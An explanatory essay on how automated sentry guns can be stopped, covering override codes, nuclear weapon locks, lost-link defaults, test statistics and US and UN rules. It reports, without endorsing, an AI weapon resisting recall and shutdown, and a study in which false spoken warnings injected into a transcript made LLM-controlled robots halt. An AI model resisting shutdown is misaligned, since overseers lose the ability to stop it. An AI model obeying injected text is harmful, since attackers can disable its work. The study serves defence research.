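Any control that stops a gun can also help an attacker disable it. If a sentry gun accepts every stop command, an attacker who gets hold of a console can switch off part of the border defence. Requiring a code makes this harder, but an operator who has just seen the gun fire on a lost soldier may mistype the code or enter it too late to save him.

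A gun that fires 1,000 rounds a minute fires about 67 in the four seconds an operator spends typing a stop code. In the earlier invented example, the override prevented 56% of wrongful shots. If the code slowed operators down so that 50% of them acted in time instead of 70%, and 5% of those mistyped it, the override would prevent only 38%. The password that the Super aEgis II reportedly requires doesn't cause this delay, because the operator enters it before the gun can fire.

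### Why stopping needs less proof than firing

The cost comparison that sets the threshold for a voice check also works for commands. If *p* is the probability that a stop command is genuine, C_ignore the cost of ignoring a genuine one and C_pause the cost of obeying a false one, the gun should stop when:

*p* > C_pause / (C_pause + C_ignore)

If ignoring a genuine command to stop is 99 times as bad as leaving the gun idle for a minute, the gun should stop when there is more than a 1% chance that the command is genuine. With an order to fire, the worse error is obeying a false one. If that is 99 times as bad as ignoring a genuine order, the gun should fire only when there is more than a 99% chance that the order is genuine. During an assault, people can also die because a gun is idle. If the two errors are equally bad, both thresholds become 50%.

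A simple scheme based on this reasoning could look like this:

| Command | Who can give it | Proof required | If the proof is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Anyone at the console or in the guard post | None | The gun stops anyway |
| Restart | The operator on duty | A personal code, after checking why someone stopped the gun | The gun stays off |
| Live fire | Two operators together | Each enters a personal code and judges the target separately | The gun holds fire |

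Letting anyone in the guard post stop the gun doesn't let an intruder do so, as long as the post is locked and someone is inside. A stop command sent by radio needs more protection. The console can automatically attach encrypted proof of its identity to each command, much as an aircraft's transponder does. If the console's key has expired, the gun can still accept stop commands from it but refuse restart commands.

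An attacker can cause a false stop fairly easily under this scheme. If restarting takes a minute, an attacker can run 300 metres before the gun works again. Every stop should therefore sound an alarm, and soldiers have to cover the ground until the gun is back in action.

The rule that two people must authorise live fire suits approval mode. In veto mode the gun fires unless an operator stops it, so the two people would instead have to authorise the switch into that mode. If one operator mistakes a harmless person for an attacker 10% of the time, two independent operators both do so 1% of the time. But if the second operator copies the first in half of all cases, they both make the mistake 5.5% of the time.

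### Codes on nuclear weapons

Armies have thought hardest about operator codes for nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s American officials visited an airfield in Germany where a German pilot sat in an aircraft loaded with American nuclear weapons. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. He said he would shoot the pilot if the plane took off without permission, and one of the visitors told him to shoot the bomb instead. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, quotes this report by Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser.

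In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for the American nuclear weapons in Europe. The modern version is the permissive action link, which *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter in a Department of Defense handbook, defines as a device that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. It can stop a thief, an ally or a rogue officer who has the weapon without the code, but it can't verify that the person entering the code is authorized or that the order is sensible.

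The number of attempts a lock allows matters as much as the length of the code. The early locks used four digits, which allows 10,000 combinations. A thief who tried one every ten seconds could try them all in about 28 hours. If the lock allows only five attempts, his chance of guessing the code is 1 in 2,000 with four digits and 1 in 200 billion with 12. Later American locks have 12 digits and limit the number of attempts. According to Anderson, the weapons laboratories found that people couldn't use longer codes in battlefield conditions.

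A limit on attempts also lets anyone who reaches the keypad disable the weapon by entering wrong codes. That risk is acceptable if it keeps a thief from setting off a nuclear bomb, but an intruder facing a sentry gun may want to disable it. The limit should apply to attempts to restart or fire the weapon, never to attempts to stop it.

People who work with nuclear weapons speak of the "always/never rule", which requires that a weapon always detonate when the president orders it and never otherwise. The Department of Defense sets a limit for part of the "never" requirement. Under normal conditions, the chance of a nuclear detonation before the arming signals arrive must be at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. Extra locks make an unwanted detonation less likely, but they also make it more likely that a genuine order will fail. If a genuine order has to pass three independent locks,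 each of which wrongly stays shut 1% of the time, about 3% of genuine orders fail.

One part of the nuclear design would suit a sentry gun. A switch inside the nuclear weapon blocks the firing circuit until it receives a particular pattern of electrical pulses that signals human intent. The weapon doesn't store this pattern, so a person has to enter it. Any other pattern makes the switch lock in a safe position. If a sentry gun kept no copy of its live-fire code, a software fault couldn't supply the code.

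In the late 1970s American planners worried that a Soviet strike could kill everyone able to release the codes, leaving the weapons intact but useless. One answer was to split a code among several officers so that any two could reconstruct it. Suppose the code is 7. The designer draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives three officers one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One officer alone can't find the code, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use the same principle with much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic.

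Requiring any two of three officers, rather than two named ones, also makes the code easier to use when someone is missing. If each officer is available 90% of the time, a rule that requires two named officers can be met 81% of the time, while a rule that accepts any two of three can be met 97% of the time. The same arrangement would let a guard post keep its rule of two when one operator is ill or dead.

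### When two people are not two checks

Shared control worked in at least one famous case. In October 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine under attack from American practice depth charges wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. In Anderson's account, three officers had to agree to the launch, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

In 2007, a US Air Force crew flew six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake, and the warheads were missing for 36 hours. Handlers, ground crew, a driver, a control centre and the aircraft's navigator all had a chance to notice. If each had independently missed such an error one time in ten, all five would have missed it one time in 100,000. But the staff had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist, and people skipped their checks or relied on someone else's.

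Two operators who approve a gun's targets all night could both start approving them out of habit. Separate screens would help, especially if neither operator could see the other's answer before giving their own. But both operators might still be relying on the same camera and the same mistaken label from the gun.

### The disputed story of the eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the US Air Force had set the code for unlocking its Minuteman nuclear missiles to 00000000. He said its commanders worried more about being unable to launch in time than about an unauthorised launch. Media reports said the practice lasted from 1962 to 1977. The Air Force later told Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), which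 relied on a report in Foreign Policy.

Blair (2015) answered by quoting the launch manuals. In the 1973 version, crews were to leave eight code switches at zero under normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. The 1978 version added a step for entering an unlock code. A declassified Air Force history of 1977 describes a change that removed the enabling code from the launch centres, so that crews would have to receive it with the launch order. The Air Force wanted to let one crew member sleep on duty, which weakened the two-person rule, so it needed a technical safeguard to compensate.

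Anderson notes that others accept the zeros but say they were only the "use control" code, separate from the authorisation. The name of the code is therefore still disputed, as is the Air Force's denial. But Blair's documents are strong evidence that, before 1977, crews could unlock the missiles without a secret from outside. A code that everyone on duty already knows may prevent an accident, but using it doesn't show that anyone gave permission.

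### Changing codes, sharing them and entering them under threat

The pressure to share codes would be stronger at a guard post, where shifts change daily and a locked-out operator may be in immediate danger. A sergeant might write the code on the console so that a tired replacement doesn't have to remember it. Personal codes are safer here too, and they let the gun's log record who did what. But they only work if enough people on each shift have one, because otherwise people will start lending theirs.

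Codes can also leak during maintenance. Designers of the nuclear locks realised that a technician might learn the code while replacing a power supply, so they could not use the same code in every weapon. Later devices had separate codes for different tasks and let crews change codes in the field, for example after they had released one because of a false alarm. An army with several sentry guns could likewise give the repair crew a code that opens the housing but doesn't enable live fire.

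A code change has to reach both the console and the gun. If the connection is down at that moment, the gun keeps the old code and rejects the new one. Accepting both codes for a day avoids this, but carries the same risk as accepting a patrol's old password. A stop command that needs no code is unaffected.

A duress code, like the one suggested earlier for a soldier held at gunpoint, could also help a captured operator. The right response to the code depends on what the captor wants. If he wants the gun to fire, it can simulate a fault and alert headquarters. If he wants it switched off so that his friends can walk past, holding fire gives him what he wants, and only the alert helps. The captor may also know that duress codes exist and demand both codes, or make the operator enter the code twice.

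Somebody also has to act on the alert. During the Second World War, German forces in the Netherlands captured a radio operator working for British intelligence and made him keep transmitting. His messages lacked the agreed security check, but his superiors in London ignored the omission and kept sending agents, about 50 of whom died.

### What the gun does when it loses contact

A lost-link default is what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. A gun can't distinguish a broken cable from an operator who isn't sending commands, so the console has to send a regular signal to show that the link works. If the gun waits three seconds before treating a missing signal as a lost link, it can fire another 50 rounds. A shorter wait reduces that number but makes the gun react to brief interruptions.

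Four defaults are possible:

| Default | Who is in most danger | What an enemy gains by cutting the link |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | The soldiers behind the gun | A gun that doesn't shoot |
| Continue the last order | Anyone who surrenders or arrives after the order | A gun that its owners can't call off |
| Return to manual control | The soldier who has to reach the gun, and the post until he does | Several minutes without the gun |
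| Fire freely | Friends, civilians and people trying to surrender | A gun that may shoot its own side |

If a gun continues its last order after the link fails, the effect depends on the order. An order to fire one burst at one man ends within seconds, but an order to guard a sector in veto mode has no natural end, and nobody can veto a shot remotely without the link. Under the earlier invented figures, a gun in veto mode shot 44% of the harmless people its software selected, and without the link it shoots all of them. In approval mode, losing the link cuts that share from 6% to zero, but it also cuts the share of attackers shot from 56% to zero.

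A link's average reliability is a poor guide to how often the default will matter. A link that works 99% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year, and if those hours fall at random, few will coincide with an attack. But an enemy can choose when the link fails by jamming it, which means drowning the radio signal in noise. If he does this whenever he attacks, the gun will follow its default in every attack, even if the rules require human approval. A buyer should therefore treat the default as the gun's actual policy in battle.

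A fixed gun has an advantage over a drone or a vehicle because its owners can link to it by buried cable and keep radio as a backup. An enemy can still cut the cable, but he has to find it first. If the link fails on an ordinary night, holding fire and alerting the guard post looks like the best default, since soldiers nearby can take over. An army expecting an invasion might choose differently, because a jammer could then silence every gun on the front at once. Letting the guns fire freely would protect the post better, but would put the army's own retreating soldiers in front of guns that nobody could stop remotely.

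A 2012 Pentagon directive partly settled what American armed unmanned systems may do when the link fails. A system designed to fire only at targets a human had selected could not choose new ones after losing contact, but it could still attack a target that an authorised operator had already selected. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version includes degraded communications, jamming and spoofing (sending false signals) among the possible causes of failure.

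### Robots that stop for false warnings

Spoofing can also stop a machine whose link is working. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, tested this on a simulated household robot controlled by a language model. At each step, the model received a picture of a room, a task and a transcript of nearby speech, then chose an action. They added short, false safety warnings to the transcript and counted how often the robot stopped. They tested four models with seven sets of instructions, one ordinary and six meant as defences.

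With the ordinary instructions and the five most effective warnings, the models stopped in 45% to 84% of trials, or 68% on average. Some single phrases stopped a model every time. The paper's headline figure is 98.3%, for one model that received three different warnings. The paper's introduction attributes that figure to longer conversations, but the highest rate reported for those is 87.0%.

The strictest defence was an instruction for the models to ignore everything they heard. It cut false stops to 12% on average, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine spoken hazards. One model stopped in only 10% of trials but wasted its turn in another 88%, mostly by acknowledging the warning instead of keeping the robot working. Another defence was an instruction to obey only a registered voice, but the models still stopped in 58% of trials because they received text and had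 no voice to check.

Part of this trade-off comes from the test's design, because the genuine and false warnings used the same kinds of words and the models had no readings from the motor or other equipment to check them against. Steinberg and Gal accept that a separate safety system might do better, and they recommend checking where a command comes from before the language model sees it. Voice matching could do some of that checking, though it makes errors at a distance. The results also concern simulated robots in homes, and nothing in the public record suggests that an existing sentry gun takes spoken stop commands through a language model.

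The hardest case for an automated gun is a shout to stop from the person it is shooting at. He may be the first to know that the gun has made a mistake, and he is unlikely to have the operator's code. In the Gettysburg incident, the person who radioed "Stop shooting at us" was right. But if a gun stops for any such shout, attackers will use it too. A designer could have the shout pause the firing for a few seconds and call an operator, who then decides whether to resume. Repeated shouts should not extend the pause, because an attacker could then keep the gun from firing indefinitely.

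### A proposal for keys made from target data

Nyagudi Musandu, an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposed a different kind of code for autonomous weapons, which the weapon generates itself instead of a person typing it (Musandu, 2014). Each time the weapon senses a target, it builds a "codified key", a record of the time, the target's location and behaviour, whether it seems hostile, and which friendly units are nearby. The key then activates one of 14 rules. Some allow an attack, one leaves it to a human, and others forbid it, for instance because the target has surrendered or a ceasefire has begun. If a key activates conflicting rules, the weapon cancels the action and waits for a new key.

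Cancelling when the rules conflict is a sensible default, and the stored keys would help investigators after a mistake. But these keys don't authenticate anyone. If the software labels a farmer as a hostile fighter, it writes that label into the key, and the key can then permit the attack. Musandu acknowledges that tampering or deception could cause an unwanted attack. He wrote no software for the design and reported no test, so there is no evidence that it would make a weapon's decisions safer.

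### Whether a weapon could resist recall

In the cases so far, a stop command has failed because of a missing code, a broken link or faulty equipment. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argue that an autonomous weapon might also receive a valid command and ignore it. A system pursuing a goal may treat being switched off as an obstacle, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In their invented scenario, commanders try to recall a unit after a crisis has eased, but the unit has orders to "defend at all costs" and interprets the recall as contradicting them.

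The argument applies to a weapon whose software both plans how to achieve the goal and decides whether to obey a recall. It is much weaker for a sentry gun whose stop button cuts the firing circuit directly, because the software cannot block the command. An army could lose that protection by routing every command through one program for convenience, or by deploying the weapon where only a radio message can reach it.

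The claim that AI "resists shutdown", in Colijn and Podar's summary of risks, is a prediction about future weapons, since they name no weapon that has done so. The accidents in South Africa and Iraq don't count as examples, because the South African board blamed a broken pin and the Patriot launchers acted on an order that their commander had misjudged. A manufacturer could test the prediction by ordering a weapon to stop at many points during simulated missions, including when stopping would make the mission fail, and publish how often it stopped.

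## Combined failures, testing and legal requirements

One condition can disable several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, an automated gun might check a spoken code, look for raised hands and let an operator stop it, all to avoid shooting a harmless person. A storm at night can drown out the code, hide the raised hands and weaken the operator's radio link at the same moment. If each safeguard failed 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three would fail together once in a million occasions, but that figure doesn't apply when the failures share a cause.

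### How much a shared cause matters

Suppose that conditions are normal on 95% of occasions, and each of the three layers then fails 1% of the time. On the other 5%, noise, darkness or jamming affects all three, and each fails half the time. The average failure rate of each layer is:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.45%

A designer who measured the layers one at a time and multiplied the averages would expect all three to fail together about 4 times in 100,000, since 0.0345³ ≈ 0.00004. The correct calculation treats the two kinds of occasion separately:

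0.95 × 0.01³ + 0.05 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.00625

That is about 6 in 1,000, some 150 times the designer's estimate. Nearly all of these joint failures happen in bad conditions, so most of the obvious improvements achieve very little:

| Change to the gun | Joint failures in 100,000 occasions |
|---|---|
| None | 625 |
| Each layer fails 0.1% of the time in normal conditions instead of 1% | 625 |
| A fourth layer with the same weaknesses | 313 |
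| The gun detects 90% of the bad occasions and holds fire | 63 |
| One of the three layers fails only 1% of the time in all conditions | 13 |

Making one layer immune to the shared cause of failure helps far more than adding another vulnerable layer. For example, a metal stop that keeps the barrel from turning towards the patrol path works just as well in the dark. Holding fire in bad conditions also helps, but it gives attackers an incentive to strike during storms.

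The 5% is an average over quiet nights and attacks. If an enemy jams the radio and attacks in the dark, every occasion during the attack is a bad one, and the three layers fail together one time in eight. A refugee or retreating soldier who reaches the gun that night has much less protection than the yearly average.

Shared causes of failure can come from inside the system as well as from the weather or the enemy. A single power failure may have disabled two of the British Tornado's transponder modes. Two operators looking at the same wrongly labelled picture can make the same mistake, and a faulty software update can affect every gun on a border overnight.

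### What a clean test record can prove

A gun with a true failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of getting through *n* independent trials without failing. Testers usually set the upper limit on *p* at the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 300 clean trials, they can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To support a rate below 0.1%, they need 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,700 trials with one failure.

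The claim applies only to the conditions tested. If testers ran all 3,000 trials in normal conditions, the gun in the example would have a 99.7% chance of completing them without a failure. The maker could then claim a failure rate below 0.1%, although the rate in service would be more than six times that. If 150 of the 3,000 trials took place in bad conditions, matching the 5% in the example, the testers should expect about 19 failures. If they tested only in bad conditions, 23 trials would give them a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

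The trials also have to be independent. Running 3,000 trials with the same sergeant on the same path mostly shows how the gun responds to that sergeant. Changing the software also weakens the earlier evidence, because the testers measured a different version of the gun.

### What a credible trial would include

A trial of a gun that challenges people and accepts an override would use simulated fire and many different volunteers. Someone other than the maker should choose the scenarios and keep the operators from knowing what is coming. Each safeguard discussed so far suggests something to include:

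| Part of the trial | What to count |
|---|---|
| Friends with old, wrong or half-remembered codes | How many the gun would have shot, and how many the operator saved |
| Civilians who stay silent, including some who can't hear or understand the challenge | The same, plus what the gun did when they ran or froze |
| People who surrender in different ways, some of them after firing has started | Rounds fired after a clear signal |
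| Wind, engines, shouting and gunfire | Errors at each distance and noise level |
| A link that fails during the challenge, the countdown or a burst | Rounds fired after the failure |
| Distracted or tired operators, some with several alerts at once | Alerts missed, time taken, and how often they refused to fire |
| Real attackers, played by soldiers | How many got through |

The attackers have to be there because a gun that never fired would otherwise get a perfect score.

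Testing every combination is impractical. For example, four kinds of visitor (a friend with the right code, a friend with the wrong one, a silent civilian and a person surrendering) and three difficulties that may each be present or absent (noise, a broken link and a distracted operator) give 4 × 8 = 32 combinations. Testing each one 3,000 times would take 96,000 trials. Organisers would have to concentrate on the combinations most likely to defeat several safeguards together.

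The operator is the slowest part to test. An operator who expects an alert every five minutes is much more watchful than one who has seen nothing for a month. If each trial needed a realistic eight-hour shift with a single alert, 3,000 trials would keep one console busy around the clock for 1,000 days. Even with several consoles, an army probably can't show that the gun and its operator together have a failure rate below 0.1% before it has to decide whether to use the gun. No maker or army seems to have published a trial of this kind for any sentry gun.

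### The Pentagon's directive

The most detailed public rules on testing such weapons are American. The January 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that apply lethal or non-lethal force, so it includes guns that fire rubber bullets. It requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries", opponents who change their behaviour to defeat the weapon. After the first operational tests, testers must check that later changes haven't degraded critical safety features. The Pentagon's test office directs separate tests for each new operating state. A new setting that moved a sentry gun from approval to veto mode would be an obvious candidate for such tests.

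The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" and for a risk of unintended engagements reduced to "acceptable levels", but it does not set a maximum failure rate or a number of trials. This leaves the 3/*n* calculation to the test planners. The directive also says that reducing failures doesn't mean "never engaging targets".

Its rules for controls are more concrete. The operator's display must show which actions he has to take and which the system will take by itself, and it must give clear feedback on the weapon's status. There must also be clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements address the kind of confusion over operating modes that contributed to Lieutenant White's death in 2003.

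The directive also requires a weapon to finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator before continuing. In veto mode, the operator must be able to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is hard to achieve with a weapon that fires as fast as a machine gun, and the directive doesn't define what level of damage is unacceptable.

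The current version of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive is less specific about lost communications than the one it replaced, because it omits a 2012 rule that kept semi-autonomous weapons from choosing new targets after losing contact. The practical difference may be small. By definition, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, so a gun that began choosing its own when the cable broke would no longer fit the category. But the directive doesn't prescribe a default response to lost contact for a gun in veto mode. The gun would have to stop once it reached its limits of time or area, and a commander could set those limits very wide.

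The category also determines who must approve the weapon. A gun that selects and fires on people in veto mode needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A gun that can only work in approval mode is semi-autonomous and doesn't need this senior review. Supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, but only for "materiel targets", such as drones and missiles. The 2012 version likewise excluded "selecting humans as targets" from the exemption. So the Pentagon could use a Bullfrog in veto mode to defend a base against drones without the senior review, but would need the review before using it that way against people.

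A weapon with both modes counts as autonomous. If the SGR-A1 were American and had the automatic setting that some accounts describe, it would need the senior review even if soldiers never used that setting.

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version of the directive, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch asked the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make the reviews transparent. It also pointed out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

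### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the head of the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but as of early December 2026 the 2023 version appears to be the latest one publicly available, although an unpublished revision may exist.

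The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", a definition that a gun in veto mode could meet. The memorandum also orders the government to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer therefore couldn't keep a secret stop control, even one meant to prevent wrongful fire.

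A week after the signing, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, warning that a rapid update to the policy could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked what would offset that risk if the new version shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the present policy, so outsiders have little to compare a new version with.

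NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers an April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon did not publish. The revision sets out an expected move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used here, that sounds like a move from approval to veto mode. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Both can be true, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine describes a possible future.

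### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 the treaty's group of government experts agreed that states should limit the types of target such a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Later drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A sentry gun can't move, so its area is already limited, and the limits on time and targets would matter more. For instance, a gun could drop out of veto mode after a few hours unless a commander renewed the order.

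Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed that autonomous weapons that remain legal should have effective human supervision, with operators able to intervene and switch them off in time. For a machine gun, "in time" would have to mean before the first burst, which in practice comes close to requiring an operator to approve firing.

News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that before the convention's review conference in November 2026, the experts reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement but left open whether it should be legally binding. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United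 States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate", its president, Julien Thöni, said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. He expects the experts to separate weapons that states can prohibit from those they can only regulate.

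Accounts differ on who was most responsible. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici"*, a Romanian article based on The Guardian's reporting, mainly blames Russia, which it accuses of unprecedented delaying tactics, and says diplomats thought the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept. It lists South Korea, which developed the best-known sentry gun, with Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the states that opposed a binding law and preferred a non-binding accord.

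The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. It reminded governments that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations the month before. That is more states than belong to the convention, but General Assembly resolutions on weapons are only recommendations.

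### What is binding

The requirements that bear on a sentry gun differ a good deal in legal force:

| Requirement | Whom it binds | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law of war, including the duty to spare civilians and people who surrender | All parties to an armed conflict, though some treaty rules bind only the states that joined | Binding law |
| Legal review of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | States that joined the protocol, including South Korea but not the United States | Binding law, but without a required test method or a duty to publish |
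| Directive 3000.09 | The US Department of Defense | Internal orders, which the department can waive or rewrite |
| The Pentagon's "responsible AI" memo of 2021 | Nobody, strictly speaking | Guidance that staff are expected to follow |
| Conclusions of the UN experts, and General Assembly resolutions | Nobody | Political commitments and recommendations |
| The agreement that the UN experts are to develop by 2028 | Nobody yet | Undecided |

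Article 36 obliges a state to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. South Korea should therefore have reviewed the SGR-A1 before adopting it. If it did, the result isn't public.

### Whether testing and existing law are enough

Some states at the November conference argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. On this view, the law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, and commanders and states are responsible for how they use it. Testing then shows where a particular weapon can be used lawfully. A ban on a whole category of weapons could also rule out one that would have harmed fewer civilians than the alternative, as in Wood's example of the drone and the guided bomb.

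Such a category is also hard to define. International talks have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the term is disputed even within the Pentagon's own debate, and wants to update the existing definitions rather than replace them.

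The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or have effects nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest. It doubts that users can foresee and limit these weapons' effects well enough to protect civilians. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would also ban weapons that humans can't meaningfully control. The UN human rights office says that without a ban, weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminals, who are unlikely to carry out legal reviews.

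Relying on tests makes sense only if the tests are good, and there is some recent evidence on how carefully the Pentagon follows its own guidance. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Four said the requirements for their project weren't aligned with the 2021 memo, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of which were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, a buyer who doesn't know whether monitoring will continue can't be sure that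 a test result still applies a year later.

Better testing would answer part of the objection. If tests measured how often a gun fails to detect raised hands in the rain, an army could decide not to use it in those conditions. But testing could not establish what share of the people who approach next year will be refugees or lost soldiers, and in the earlier gate example that share determined whether most of the people shot were friends or intruders. A ban on guns that select people as targets doesn't depend on knowing that share, though its disadvantages are greatest in a mass assault with the radio jammed.

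A ban would seem to restrict the use of sentry guns fairly little on ordinary nights. Most proposed bans would not cover a gun in approval mode, whose operator selects each target. South Korea appears to use its guns that way already, so a ban would mainly remove an option it says it doesn't use.

Enforcing the ban would be harder, because the two modes may differ only in a setting. An inspector who finds a gun in approval mode can't tell how its owner will set it during an attack. A treaty could adopt the Pentagon's rule and treat any gun with both modes as autonomous. But inspectors would then need access to the software, which armies are usually reluctant to give.
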